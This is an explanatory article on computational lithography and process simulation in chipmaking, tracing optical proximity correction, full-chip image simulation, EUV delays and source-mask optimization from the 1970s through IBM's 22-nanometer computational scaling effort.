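# Computational lithography and process simulation: how computing fed back into chipmaking

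## How chips are printed and where computing enters

Computational lithography uses computer models of light and chemistry to decide what pattern a chipmaker should put on a photomask. A photomask is a patterned plate whose image a machine projects onto a silicon wafer to print one layer of a chip. Process simulation uses computer models of the other manufacturing steps to predict how a given sequence of heating, etching and implanting will change the silicon, and how the resulting transistor will behave. Engineers also use software to draw and check the circuits themselves. Chipmakers have relied more and more on such calculations since the 1970s. The calculations run on earlier generations of chips, so cheaper computing has helped make later computing cheaper still.

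That loop has drawn attention from outside the industry because it resembles one that many people expect in artificial intelligence. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) remark that automating the work of process engineers could evoke a "singularity", at which AI learns to build more of itself. But they work at Lam Research, which makes etching and deposition machines, and they report that engineers still develop these processes by intuition and experience, and often by trial and error. Understanding why this is so after decades of simulation requires knowing how a chip is printed.

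### From drawing to wafer

A chip begins as a layout, a drawing of the flat shapes in each of its layers. Some shapes will become parts of transistors, others the metal wires between them. A mask maker writes each layer's shapes onto a mask. In the factory, one machine coats a silicon wafer with resist, a light-sensitive film. Another machine, the scanner, projects a reduced image of the mask onto the resist many times across the wafer, so that one wafer carries many copies of the same chip. Usually, the light makes the resist soluble, and a developer washes away the exposed parts, leaving a stencil. Gases or liquids then etch the material that the stencil leaves bare. In other steps, a beam of ions implants atoms such as boron or arsenic in the bare areas, which changes how the silicon conducts.

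The factory then lays down new material and fresh resist, and the cycle repeats with the next mask. De Bisschop (2015), in *How to make lithography patterns print*, a review from the Belgian research center imec, describes the finished device as the three-dimensional stack built up by these cycles. According to *How microchips are made*, by ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced scanners, modern chips have up to 100 layers, which must line up with one another to within nanometers (millionths of a millimeter).

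Chip manufacturing takes 400 to 1,400 steps, depending on the product, according to *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2021). An average wafer spends about 12 weeks in the factory, and a wafer on an advanced process can spend 14 to 20. Newer nodes, or generations of manufacturing technology, require more steps. *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems* gives 200 to 500 steps for a batch of 25 wafers at nodes of 40 nanometers and older, and 1,000 to 2,000 at 16 nanometers and below.

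### How fine a pattern light can print

One formula governs the size of the finest pattern that a scanner can print:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / NA

The half-pitch, the usual measure of resolution, is half the distance from one line to the next in the densest repeating pattern. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. In air it cannot exceed 1, but water between the lens and the wafer raises it to 1.35. The remaining factor, k1, is a dimensionless number that reflects how close to its limits the chipmaker runs the rest of the process.

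The formula follows from how a fine grating spreads light. A set of lines splits the light into separate beams, or diffraction orders. One goes straight on and the others fan out on both sides, at wider angles for finer lines. Lines form on the wafer only where at least two beams interfere, since a single beam would light it evenly. *Depth of Focus*, a textbook treatment, works through the case where light falls straight onto the mask. The central beam and its two nearest neighbors must then all get through the lens, which passes spatial frequencies (repeats per unit of length) up to NA/wavelength. The smallest possible pitch is therefore wavelength/NA, and the half-pitch is half of that, so k1 is 0.5.

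Tilting the light allows finer lines. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Sophisticated resolution techniques* explains that oblique illumination forms the image from the central beam and only one of the side beams. These two beams can pass through opposite edges of the lens, twice as far apart as before, so the lines can be twice as fine and k1 falls to 0.25. Two beams any farther apart would not both fit through the lens, so 0.25 is a physical limit for a single exposure of such lines.

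The industry has used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers longest at the leading edge. With a water-immersion lens that has an NA of 1.35, the limit for this light is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nanometers. *ASML Ships TWINSCAN XT:1900i Lithography System for Volume Production* (2007) announced a scanner with that NA and a resolution of 36.5 nanometers, very close to the limit, which corresponds to a k1 of about 0.255. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, which lowers the limit. For the newest EUV lens, with an NA of 0.55, the limit is about 6 nanometers, and imec's *High NA EUV lithography* reports lines printed in 2024 at a half-pitch of 8 nanometers.

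Calculation can help print smaller features by lowering k1 in the formula. According to ASML's *CD = k1 • λ / NA*, a shorter wavelength requires new machines, light sources and materials. A larger NA requires a new lens. These changes are rare and expensive, and between them progress comes partly from lowering k1. ASML lists computational lithography among the ways to do this. Lowering k1 from 0.5 to 0.25 halves the half-pitch, but no algorithm can get k1 below 0.25 in a single exposure.

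### Why the printed shape differs from the drawn one

Evenly spaced lines are relatively easy to print. Real layouts also contain corners, line ends and isolated wires, which print poorly well before the pattern reaches the resolution limit. De Bisschop attributes this to the finite size of the lens, which cannot collect all the light that the mask diffracts. The light diffracted at the widest angles misses the lens, taking with it the finest detail, which is needed to print sharp corners.

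The online primer *Optical Proximity Correction (OPC)* describes three resulting errors. Corners come out rounded. Line ends pull back, so a wire drawn to reach a contact may stop a few nanometers short of it. Two lines drawn at the same width print at different widths if one stands alone and the other has close neighbors, because the neighbors' diffracted light overlaps with that line's own.

These errors recur whenever the same shapes appear in the same surroundings, so anyone who can predict an error can draw the mask with the opposite error to compensate. This is optical proximity correction (OPC), the oldest part of computational lithography. Near the limit of printing, a small error in the width of a mask shape causes a larger error on the wafer, even after allowing for the scanner's reduction. *Depth of Focus* notes that OPC leaves this magnification unchanged.

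A pattern must also print acceptably despite small variations in manufacturing, because the wafer is never perfectly flat and the scanner never delivers exactly the same amount of light twice. The range of focus and exposure dose within which it does so is its process window. Kirchauer (1998), in *Focus Effects and Process Window*, defines acceptable printing as keeping the resist's line width, sidewall angle and remaining thickness within set bounds. Because focus and dose interact, engineers vary them together, exposing a grid of test patterns with dose changing along one side and focus along the other, then looking for the region of good results. UCSB Nanofab's *Lithography Calibration*, a guide for users of a university cleanroom, gives an example of a window centered on a dose of 14 millijoules, plus or minus 2, with a focus range of 300 nanometers.

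Commercial chipmakers had much less room for error even two decades ago. Starikov, at Intel, wrote in *Managing across-wafer process variation* (2008) that the window was shrinking to 5 percent in dose and 120 nanometers in focus. If variation across a single wafer is allowed a quarter of that, the factory has to hold dose to about 1.2 percent and focus to 30 nanometers. A lens with a higher NA makes the focus limit tighter, since in the textbook approximation the depth of focus falls with the square of the NA. Much of the value of mask calculation is in finding masks that still print correctly when focus and dose vary, because a factory can't use a mask that works only at perfect focus.

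A program can also calculate a process window by filling in the whole grid of doses and focus settings without exposing a wafer. Kirchauer calls simulation an invaluable tool for generating these windows. The result's accuracy depends on how well the program's model of the resist matches the real film.

### Developing a process by trial

Printing is only one part of making a chip, and the models for many of the other parts are weaker. Gottscho, Kanarik and colleagues (2024), also at Lam Research, write that virtually all the processes used to make chips "have been developed, not designed, by trial and error". They contrast these processes with the chips themselves, which computers have helped to design for decades.

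The industry association SEMI describes the traditional method as building a set of test wafers, measuring them, adjusting the process steps and repeating this many times. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Semiconductor Process Development*, bringing up an advanced process costs several hundred million dollars and takes two years or more. Both articles make a case for simulation software, so they may emphasize the expense of wafers. But factory times that Varas and colleagues collected for a study of supply chains also suggest that the method is slow. If a full pass through an advanced process takes 14 to 20 weeks, two years allow only five to seven passes in sequence. Engineers save time by running many batches at once and testing short stretches of the process separately, but neither helps when a fault shows up only in the finished device.

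Even a single step is expensive to tune. A plasma etch has settings for pressure, power, gas flows and temperature, and Kanarik and colleagues estimate that each experiment costs more than a thousand dollars for the wafer, machine time and electron microscopy. Engineers therefore try on the order of a hundred combinations out of potentially many trillions. Kanarik and colleagues call this a "little data" problem, because there are too few measurements near the wanted result to build a model accurate to the atomic scale. Faster processors alone don't solve such a problem, which is data-limited, meaning that it lacks measurements. Calculating the light pattern under a known lens is algorithm-limited, because the physics is settled and the only obstacle is the amount of computation.

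### Three places for computing, and the loop between them

Chipmakers use software to prepare masks, simulate manufacturing and design circuits. Mask software predicts how each shape on the mask will print and changes the shape until the prediction matches the intended design. Simulation programs known as TCAD (technology computer-aided design) calculate what manufacturing steps do to the silicon and what currents the resulting transistor will carry. Electronic design automation (EDA) software helps engineers lay out and check circuit designs. Varas and colleagues call EDA software indispensable now that a single chip holds billions of transistors.

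Faster chips speed up all three, which in turn help produce the next generation of faster chips. TSMC of Taiwan, for example, manufactures the graphics processors (GPUs) that NVIDIA designs and now uses them in its own development work. *NVIDIA and TSMC Bring AI Into Fabs to Advance Semiconductor Design*, an NVIDIA announcement of June 2026 published by Design & Reuse, reports that GPUs improve the cost effectiveness or cycle time of mask computation by 20 to 50 percent over ordinary processors, and that chemistry simulations for new materials run 50 times faster on average. NVIDIA also reports that Synopsys, which sells design and simulation software, runs its TCAD and mask programs on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

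None of these figures measures how much sooner a new process reaches production. A simulation that finishes 50 times faster shortens engineers' wait and may let them explore more options, but the test wafer still takes months in the factory. The loop also runs through the factory because engineers need measurements of printed patterns. In De Bisschop's account, the optical part of a mask model comes directly from the known properties of the lens, the light source, the mask and the resist film. To calibrate the model of how the resist develops, engineers print test patterns, measure them and fit the model's parameters to the results. Once the mask exists, they print it and measure again, and if a pattern fails, they may have to return to any earlier step.

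### What computing may have done

Computing could have changed this work in three ways. It may have replaced physical trials or the people who ran them. It may have made possible something that no number of trials could have achieved. Or it may only have offset the growing difficulty of printing smaller features, with chipmakers doing more calculation to get the same print quality.

Around 1990, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, design engineers corrected some parts of a mask layout by hand. Software now generates the corrections for a whole chip. Most of these corrections would not have been made without software, because no company would have hired enough people to adjust every shape on a modern chip by hand. Some are needed only because the patterns have become harder to print. *Challenges and limits to patterning using extreme ultraviolet lithography* (2024) lists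 what mask calculations for EUV now have to include, among them stray light, lens aberrations, the thickness of the mask's absorbing layer and random variation in exposure. Several of these were minor at longer wavelengths. The same article identifies limits in the resist that calculation cannot remove, such as the distance that electrons travel through the film after it absorbs light.

Total computing time, manufacturing steps and research effort are a poor guide to how much experimental work calculation has saved. All three have grown together, and would have done so whether it had saved a great deal or very little. Measuring the saving would require knowing how much effort the same chips would have taken without calculation, and nobody has run that experiment. Better evidence comes from tasks that engineers have done both on a wafer and on a computer, and from patterns or devices that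 they could not produce until the calculation became practical.

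## Correcting masks by rule and by model in the 1990s

At first, engineers corrected masks by printing test patterns on wafers, measuring them and turning the measurements into a table of corrections. By the late 1990s, a program could simulate the printing of a whole chip and calculate the corrections from a model that engineers had fitted to a limited set of wafer measurements.

The idea of correcting masks is older than either method. Kahng and Pati, in *Subwavelength Optical Lithography*, trace it to the early 1970s. Correction became pressing when chipmakers began to print features smaller than the wavelength of their light, which Kahng and Pati date to the 0.35-micron generation. Their photograph of printed resist from a 0.22-micron process, overlaid with the drawn layout, shows short line ends, round corners and uneven line widths.

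Rieger and Stirniman (2000), in *TCAD physical verification for reticle enhancement techniques*, estimate that when lines are about as wide as the wavelength, neighboring features change their width by roughly 10 percent in either direction. For a 250-nanometer line that is 25 nanometers, which was most or all of the variation that a chipmaker could usually allow from all causes combined. At sizes below the wavelength, the distortions grow quickly, and some uncorrected features disappear.

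### Corrections from a lookup table

The simplest remedy is a bias, in which the mask maker draws a line wider if it prints too narrow. Other remedies add or remove small shapes. A serif is a small L-shaped piece added at an outward corner, or cut out of an inward one, to offset rounding. A hammerhead is a wider cap on the end of a line, which pushes the printed end back toward its drawn position. A notch thins a line where its surroundings would make it print too wide.

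In rule-based correction, a program chooses among these remedies by looking up each edge in a table. Rieger and Stirniman describe tables that list a bias for each combination of line width and spacing, with values interpolated from measurements of a test wafer. Suppose an isolated 250-nanometer line prints 20 nanometers too narrow, and the printed edge moves as far as the mask edge does. The table would then list an outward bias of 10 nanometers for each edge, and the program would apply it to every such line on the chip.

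Otto, Garofalo and colleagues (1994), in *Automated optical proximity correction*, built a system of this kind with rules for edges and corners. It was fast because it applied the rules with simple arithmetic. Its corrections placed edges more accurately on the wafer and widened the range of conditions under which the patterns printed. A table based on wafer measurements also has an advantage over a physical model, because the measured widths already include the effects of the lens, the resist and the layers underneath. Engineers can correct for all of these effects without needing a theory of any of them.

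An isolated line also blurs sooner than dense lines when the wafer is out of focus, and a bias does not fix this. Under tilted light, the two beams that form the image of dense lines reach the wafer at the same angle from opposite sides, so a small focus error changes their paths equally and the lines stay sharp. An isolated line spreads its light over all angles, so a focus error changes the paths by different amounts and blurs the image.

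Assist features make the isolated line behave more like a dense one. They are narrow bars on the mask, parallel to the line and at about the distance where its neighbors would be in a dense pattern. The bars send more of the diffracted light in the directions that dense lines would, where the lens handles focus errors well. They are too thin to print. Each bar dims the light beneath it slightly, but the resist there still receives enough light for the developer to wash it away. *Optical lithography to 2000 and beyond* (Burggraaf, 1999) quotes a mask maker who put their width at about 250 nanometers on the mask. After the usual fourfold reduction, that is some 60 nanometers on the wafer, a third of the width of the 180-nanometer lines then entering production.

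Assist features can also cause failures. According to Rieger and Stirniman, a badly placed bar can lower the contrast of the main pattern until two lines merge, or can print by accident. Programs usually placed the bars by geometric rules, even when they used simulation for everything else. They then corrected the main shapes, taking the bars' influence into account.

### Why the tables grew too large

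A lookup table works when an edge's position depends on only a few things. If engineers distinguish ten line widths and ten spacings, the table needs 100 entries for straight edges. If the next line's width and the gap beyond it also matter, it needs 10,000, and one more line and gap raise that to a million. None of these entries covers corners, line ends or shapes on the other side of the line, and each has to come from a measurement or from interpolation between measurements.

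As features shrank, more of these variables mattered. With 248-nanometer light, a shape noticeably affects the images of others within roughly a micrometer. When lines and gaps were half a micrometer wide, only the nearest neighbor fell within that distance. At 180 nanometers, two or three lines on each side do. The corrections also affect one another, because moving a line toward its neighbor changes the correction the neighbor needs. A table that assigns every bias in a single pass does not account for this effect.

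Chipmakers kept using rules after features became smaller than the wavelength. In Burggraaf's industry survey in early 1999, officials at OPC Technology, a company that sold correction software, said that many customers were meeting most of their needs at the 250- and 180-nanometer nodes by adapting existing design rules. Others in the survey expected everyone to need at least simple treatments, such as shapes added to line ends. The densest and most irregular layouts needed better correction first, along with transistor gates, whose width strongly affects circuit speed.

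### Moving the edges until the simulation is right

Model-based correction replaces the table of rules with repeated simulation and adjustment. The program first cuts the edge of every shape into short fragments that can move separately, with finer cuts near corners and line ends. It then simulates the printed pattern and measures the edge placement error, which is the distance between the simulated edge and the intended one, at a chosen point on each fragment. It moves each fragment to reduce its error, simulates the new mask and measures again. It stops when the errors are within tolerance or after a fixed number of rounds.

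Near the resolution limit, the printed edge moves farther than the mask edge, so moving a fragment by the full size of its error would overshoot. Programs therefore multiply the error by a factor below 1, called the gain, to decide how far to move the fragment. If a printed edge is 12 nanometers out of place and moves 1.6 nanometers for each nanometer on the mask, with all distances at wafer scale, a program with a gain of 0.5 moves the fragment 6 nanometers. The printed edge then moves 9.6 nanometers, leaving an error of 2.4 nanometers.

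| Round | Error before (nm) | Mask edge moves (nm) | Printed edge moves (nm) | Error left (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.92 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

Each round multiplies the error by the same factor:

new error = old error × (1 − gain × response)

Here the factor is 1 − 0.5 × 1.6, or 0.2. The third round hardly matters because it moves the edge by about 1 nanometer on the mask, a smaller change than the mask writers of the 1990s could reliably draw.

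With a gain of 1, the same edge would overshoot, and its error would shrink slowly, from 12 nanometers to −7.2, then 4.3, then −2.6. If the response were 2.5 instead of 1.6, a gain of 1 would make the error grow, from 12 to −18 to 27, while a gain of 0.5 would shrink it to −3 and then 0.75. The loop converges only if the gain times the response stays between 0 and 2, so a low gain takes some extra rounds on edges with a weak response but keeps the error from growing on edges with a strong one.

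In practice, many fragments move in each round, and they affect one another. If a neighboring fragment also moves 6 nanometers in the first round, and each nanometer of its movement shifts the first edge by 0.2 nanometers, the remaining error is 1.2 or 3.6 nanometers instead of 2.4, depending on the direction. The next simulation includes this shift, and the next move corrects for it. The loop can therefore account for interactions between fragments that a single pass through a table misses.

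Users still have to give the program a target pattern, and the drawn layout is a poor one. No scanner can print its perfectly square corners, and a program that tried to reproduce them would keep adding detail without success. Some designers had also already lengthened their line ends to allow for shortening. Rieger and Stirniman let users filter the layout into a more realistic target, with rounded corners, adjusted line ends and tighter tolerances on gates than on wiring. Kahng and Pati go further and argue that the aim should be a circuit that works as designed, not one that looks like the drawing. A wire whose exact width has no effect on the chip's speed may not need correcting, and each correction left out makes the mask cheaper to write and inspect.

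### Simulating a whole chip

The loop needs a simulation of the entire chip in every round, but the lithography simulators of the early 1990s could handle only a tiny fraction of one. Sturtevant (2011), in *Evolution of process models, part I*, traces them to a mathematical account of resist exposure and development that Rick Dill and his team at IBM introduced in 1975. The University of California at Berkeley then developed SAMPLE, the first lithography simulation package, and commercial programs followed. These simulators modeled the chemistry of the resist in detail and in three dimensions, which limited them to areas of some tens of square micrometers. A chip of one square centimeter contains two million patches of 50 square micrometers. If each patch took a minute, simulating one layer once would take nearly four years.

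By 1996 Nicolas Cobb and colleagues at Berkeley had developed a method fast enough for full chips. It combined an approximate calculation of the optical image with a very simple resist model.

The optical part starts from a theory by the British physicist Harold Hopkins. The scanner's light source is not a single point. Each point of it lights the mask from a slightly different direction and forms its own image, and the brightness of all these images adds up on the wafer. Hopkins collected the effects of the source and the lens into one function, T, which gives this formula for the intensity I at a position x on the wafer:

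I(x) = Σf Σg T(f, g) M(f) M*(g) exp[2πi(f − g)·x]

M(f) is the strength of the mask pattern at the spatial frequency f, or how much of the pattern repeats at that fineness and in that direction. M*(g) is the complex conjugate of the same quantity at another frequency, g. The exponential describes the ripple that the two frequencies make together on the wafer, and T(f, g) is how strongly the source and lens transmit that pair. The formula is slow to compute because its two sums run over every pair of frequencies that can get through the lens.

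T depends only on the machine and its settings, so engineers can analyze it once and use the result for every mask. It is in effect a large square table of numbers, and a standard operation in linear algebra, eigenvalue decomposition, splits it into a sum of much simpler tables. The image formula then becomes a sum of coherent systems:

intensity = Σk λk |φk ⊗ m|²

The mask, m, has a value of 1 where it is clear and 0 where it is opaque. Each φk is a kernel, a fixed pattern of blur obtained from T. The sign ⊗ means convolution. To find the value at one point, the program centers the kernel there, multiplies it by the mask values underneath and adds up the products. The result is the amplitude of a light wave, and its squared magnitude, written with the vertical bars and exponent, gives the brightness. The weight λk sets how much the kth kernel contributes, and Σk adds the contributions. The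 method gets its name because each term is the image that a system with perfectly coherent light would form.

The sum is exact if it includes every kernel, but the weights fall off quickly, and around ten kernels give a good approximation for the simple light sources of the period. Every term is positive or zero, so leaving some out can only make the calculated image slightly too dark, and the discarded weights limit the error.

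For a patch 2 micrometers square, under 248-nanometer light with an NA of 0.6 and a typical source, about 165 frequencies contribute to the image. Hopkins's double sum has a term for each pair of frequencies, or about 27,000 terms at each point on the wafer. Ten kernels require ten sums of 165 terms, or 1,650. The reduction is greater for larger patches, because the number of pairs rises as the square of the number of frequencies.

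Convolution allows other ways to reduce computation. Before the squaring step, the contributions of separate shapes add, so a program can compute the effect of a standard corner or rectangle in advance and look it up. When a fragment moves by a few nanometers, the program needs to add only the effect of the thin strip that has changed. It can also restrict the calculation to points near edges, since the loop uses the image nowhere else. Because distant shapes have almost no effect, many processors can work on separate parts of the chip at once. Chips also repeat the same blocks of layout many times, and a program can save far more computation by correcting a block once and reusing the result. But Kahng and Pati point out that the right correction depends on what lies around each copy, so two copies of the same block may need different masks.

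The resist model is cruder than the optical one. A full simulation solves coupled equations for the chemical reactions in the film and the spread of the reacting molecules at every depth. The simplest substitute assumes that the developer removes the resist wherever the intensity exceeds a fixed threshold. Cobb, Zakhor and colleagues (1997), in *Experimental results on optical proximity correction with variable-threshold resist model*, let the threshold change with the local image, for instance with its peak brightness and the steepness of its edge. They set the parameters from line widths measured at chosen places on a wafer. The program compares the intensity with the threshold instead of calculating the chemistry in three dimensions, and it predicts only the outline of the pattern seen from above.

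Together these simplifications increased the area a program could handle by several orders of magnitude over the older simulators, by Sturtevant's account, but they also reduced accuracy. An article in Semiconductor Digest rates the fast full-chip models as 3 to 10 times less accurate than full physical ones, and valid over a much narrower range of process conditions. Mask correction can tolerate the narrow range because it applies to a process the factory has already settled. Rieger and Stirniman describe their fitted model as a snapshot of a stable process, and contrast it with the physical simulators that engineers use to explore new settings. The fitted model becomes out of date if the factory changes its resist or its bake.

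A fitted model requires fewer experiments than a rule table. A measured entry in the table applies only to one arrangement of shapes and others very like it, while a model fitted to some arrangements can predict many that nobody has printed, because optical theory accounts for most of the difference between them. Engineers still need test wafers to fit the model, but they no longer have to measure every family of shapes that a designer might draw.

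### Tests on wafers

By 1997 enough companies sold correction software that SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers, could compare their products. Semiconductor Digest's *SEMATECH benchmarks OPC software, mask-writers* (1997) describes the project, J111. Five suppliers corrected the same test pattern at five levels of complexity, and mask makers wrote the results on 12 plates using six different machines. Zhang, Morrow and Schellenberg (1998) extended the comparison to wafers printed with both 365-nanometer and deep ultraviolet light in *Optical proximity correction*, which counts six levels of correction rather than five. It made sense to vary the mask writer as well as the software, because a fine correction is useless if the machine cannot draw it. Kahng and Pati judged that the mask-making equipment of the time could not reliably produce corrected masks for features below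 180 nanometers.

They also saw a more basic limit. Correction can compensate for distortion only in features that print, and transistor gates narrower than 180 nanometers typically did not print on 248-nanometer equipment.

Another SEMATECH project, Delphi, went well past that point in 1998 by combining correction with an alternating phase-shifting mask. On such a mask, the clear areas on the two sides of a line differ in thickness, so light from one side is half a wavelength out of step with light from the other. The two waves cancel where they overlap, which leaves a narrow, very dark line. Semiconductor Digest's *"Manufacturable" 100-nm features from 248-nm lithography* (1998) reports that the team printed lines with a target width of 100 nanometers using 248-nanometer light and a lens with an NA of 0.53, and calls the line-width control good.

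The result is consistent with the resolution limit, which applies to half-pitch and is 0.25 × 248 / 0.53, or about 117 nanometers, for this machine. A line can be narrower than that if the spaces around it are wider. John Petersen, who led Delphi, told Burggraaf that the project's roadmap assumed spaces twice as wide as the lines. The method could make the transistor gates on a chip shorter, and therefore faster, but they would be farther apart than their width alone would suggest.

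The work took a year and relied heavily on both simulation and experiment. The team used PROLITH, a commercial lithography simulator, to adjust the size and position of the assist features and other corrections. A second program, TEMPEST from Berkeley, calculated how light passes through the uneven surface of the mask. The engineers then checked the phase-shifting design on test masks without any correction, had the corrected masks made, printed wafers and took thousands of measurements with an electron microscope to find the best process conditions. Phase shifting provided the resolution but left lines in different surroundings with different widths, which would have made the fine lines useless in a circuit. The correction removed those differences.

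These were test patterns, which could avoid a problem that arises in real layouts. The areas on either side of every critical line must have opposite phases. If three areas all lie close to one another, at least two must share a phase, however the mask is calculated. Kahng and Pati treat the problem as coloring a graph with two colors, which is possible only if the graph has no loop with an odd number of steps. Where such a loop exists, the designer has to move a shape or the mask maker has to find a workaround.

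Even so, chipmakers took the result as a reason to keep their equipment. Robert Socha of National Semiconductor, an engineer on the project, said the team was optimistic that its 248-nanometer machines could "survive a few more generations". By February 1999, according to Burggraaf, companies including Texas Instruments, Micron, NEC, Samsung, IBM, AMD and Lucent were already printing 180-nanometer features with such machines.

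### Who sold the software

Several companies brought correction to market. MicroUnity supplied the assist features and the biasing software for Delphi. Rieger and Stirniman had co-founded Precim in 1993. It merged in 1997 into Avant!, a design software company that sold a model-based program named Taurus-OPC. Tech Monitor reported that OPC Technology, founded in 1997, had agreed to be bought by Mentor Graphics, a larger design software company. Mentor added the correction software to Calibre, its program for checking finished layouts.

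Chipmakers had strong reasons to want correction and checking together. Schellenberg's *Optimal insertion points for OPC and PSM in design flows* recounts a series of SEMATECH workshops in the mid-1990s at which designers, mask makers and lithographers discussed who should alter the layout, and when. They chose the layout verification step, followed by a new check of the corrected shapes, over the mask shop. By one estimate, more than $40 million had already been spent on a design by the time it reached the mask shop, and nobody wanted a program to change millions of shapes after the last check. OPC Technology's president said that many of Mentor's customers would use correction in production only if it came with verification they trusted.

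The new check used the same kind of model as the correction. Rieger and Stirniman's version simulated the full corrected mask, flagged every edge outside its tolerance and tested whether any assist feature would print. It could find a misplaced shape or a correction loop that had failed to converge. But it could miss an error in the fitted model, because the correction and the check would share that error, and the factory would then discover it on the wafer.

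## Keeping 193-nanometer light in use while EUV was late

Chipmakers began production with 193-nanometer light in the early 2000s and expected to replace it within a few years. Instead, they printed the finest layers of every leading chip with it until 2018, and they still use it for most layers. Calculation helped them print finer patterns with each exposure until they came close to the limit, a k1 of 0.25. After that, finer patterns required more processing steps.

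### Why EUV took so long

Hiroo Kinoshita projected the first EUV images in Japan in the mid-1980s, as Hofman recounts in *Making EUV* (2022), a history written for ASML. In 1997 Intel, AMD and Motorola set up EUV LLC to pay for its development. According to MicroDesign Resources (2000), members received the right of first refusal on the machines that equipment makers would build with the technology.

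The early hope was to start production with EUV around 2005, but the date was repeatedly pushed back. According to SemiWiki, a website about the chip industry, forecasts made in 2003 put EUV in 2009, and those made in 2005 put it in 2011. By 2006 the date was 2013, and it later became 2015. The industry dropped its plans for 157-nanometer light from fluorine lasers, a less ambitious successor to 193-nanometer light.

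The light source caused much of the delay. Nearly everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the beam has to travel through a vacuum and reflect off mirrors, including a mirrored mask, instead of passing through lenses. Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography has yet to find its way into the fab* puts the theoretical maximum reflectivity of such mirrors at about 70 percent, so less than 3 percent of the light survives ten reflections. Hans Meiling of ASML said in Semiconductor Engineering's *The Evolution Of EUV* that developers tried water as a source material before turning to tin, which a powerful laser heats into a plasma that emits EUV light. In 2013 ASML's source reliably delivered 55 watts, but the company needed 125 to reach its 2014 target of 70 wafers an hour.

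A weak source also made it harder to find a good resist. An EUV photon carries 14 times the energy of a 193-nanometer photon, so the same dose of energy contains a fourteenth as many photons. With so few photons, chance variation in where they land roughens the printed edges. A more sensitive resist lets the scanner work faster, but it is exposed with even fewer photons, which adds to the roughness.

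Kemp and Wurm (2006) judged in *EUV lithography*, a SEMATECH review, that the source, masks, optics and resist all still needed significant work, although suppliers were already delivering the first trial machines. In the mid-2010s, when Intel and TSMC were testing EUV scanners in their factories, IEEE Spectrum reported that the machines were producing wafers 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with a goal of 95 percent for 193-nanometer scanners. Engineers were still working on the masks and pellicles, the thin films that protect masks from contamination.

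Samsung began making chips with EUV in late 2018, and TSMC followed in 2019 with its N7+ process. Until then, the industry relied on 193-nanometer light. Most companies adopted the immersion version at the 45-nanometer node and used it through the first 7-nanometer processes.

### Getting more from each exposure

Even before 2007, optics alone had not improved fast enough to meet the industry's schedule of doubling the number of transistors in the same area every two years, which requires reducing feature size by about 30 percent each time. *Computational scaling* (Strenski, 2009), an article from IBM, estimates that shorter wavelengths and better lenses reduced feature size by 10 percent a year, or 19 percent over two years. To make up the difference, k1 had to fall by about 14 percent every two years. Once lenses reached an NA of 1.35 in 2007, the optical improvement stopped, and any further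 gain from a single exposure had to come from k1.

One way to lower k1 was to calculate the shape of the light source together with the mask. Dense lines print best under tilted light, and the right tilt depends on their pitch. With 193-nanometer light and an NA of 1.35, lines at a pitch of 80 nanometers need light that enters the lens 89 percent of the way from its center to its edge, while lines at a pitch of 120 nanometers need light that enters 60 percent of the way out. A real layer contains many pitches, and often wires in two directions. Strenski notes that a source with two bright spots, called a dipole, prints parallel lines well at certain pitches, but at the expense of wires running the other way.

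Engineers used to choose from a few standard sources, such as rings and pairs of spots, and then correct the mask for the one they had chosen. In 2001 Alan Rosenbluth and colleagues at IBM published a method for optimizing both together, now called source-mask optimization. The image on the wafer is the sum of the images formed by each point of the source:

I(x) = Σs ws |Es(x)|²

Here ws is the brightness of source point s, and Es(x) is the amplitude of the light reaching position x on the wafer when only that point is lit. If the mask is fixed, the intensity depends linearly on the brightness values, and finding the best source is a well-understood problem. If the source is fixed, the intensity depends quadratically on the mask pattern, and a program can settle on a mask that no small change would improve, even though a very different one would print better. Optimizing both is harder because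 the best source changes with the mask. Rosenbluth's team first worked out which set of diffracted beams would form the best image, then calculated a mask to produce them.

*Computational Lithography*, by Melville, Rosenbluth and colleagues, describes a later version of the method that combines local and global searches to look for the source and mask whose image changes least as exposure conditions vary. Its reasons for using the method include the limits of human intuition and the impossibility of trying every combination. The resulting sources can be irregular patches of light that an engineer would be unlikely to draw, and scanners needed new hardware to produce them. Research collected in *Proceedings Volume 7640*, from a 2010 conference, compared sources made by custom diffractive plates with those from a programmable illuminator and found that they matched well enough for a factory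 to transfer a process from one to the other.

Programs also added more assist features and began using simulation to place them. In the same years, they had to include physics that earlier programs could ignore. De Bisschop writes that when mask correction came into practical use in the early 1990s, programs ignored the polarization of light and treated the mask as infinitely thin. Neither simplification works well for a high-NA lens and a modern mask. Beams that meet at steep angles interfere differently depending on their polarization. The mask's light-blocking film, tens of nanometers thick, shifts the best focus of some patterns relative to others, so two patterns that each tolerate a reasonable focus error may print well together only over a small range of focus.

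Calculating the film's effect exactly means solving Maxwell's equations, which is too slow for a whole mask, so software companies developed approximations from the early 2000s on. Much of this work only kept predictions accurate as patterns became harder to print. The companies also extended the models to predict how a pattern prints when focus or dose is off. This widened the process window by letting the correction program reduce the variation instead of only centering the result.

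### IBM's computational scaling

IBM tried to turn these methods into a strategy for a whole node. In September 2008, it announced what it called the industry's first computationally based production process for the 22-nanometer node (*IBM Develops Computational Scaling Solution for Next Generation '22nm' Semiconductors*). The program centered on source-mask optimization and also included simulation of manufacturing steps, a supercomputing center shared with Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and New York State, and tools for settling design rules jointly with the circuit designers. Mentor Graphics supplied correction software, and Toppan Printing worked on the masks.

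The stated aim was to "minimize the use of double patterning", which splits a dense layer over two exposures. Strenski explains that IBM wanted to avoid the approach the rest of the industry was preparing, which used two or even three exposures per layer and confined designers to wires in one direction at nearly one pitch. That approach made wafers more expensive and moved much of the difficulty onto the designers. If a better source and mask allowed a layer to print in one exposure, the factory would need one fewer mask, and every wafer would skip a pass through the scanner and etcher. Using computing to replace manufacturing steps is worth more to a factory than using it to replace a trial, because the saving recurs with each wafer.

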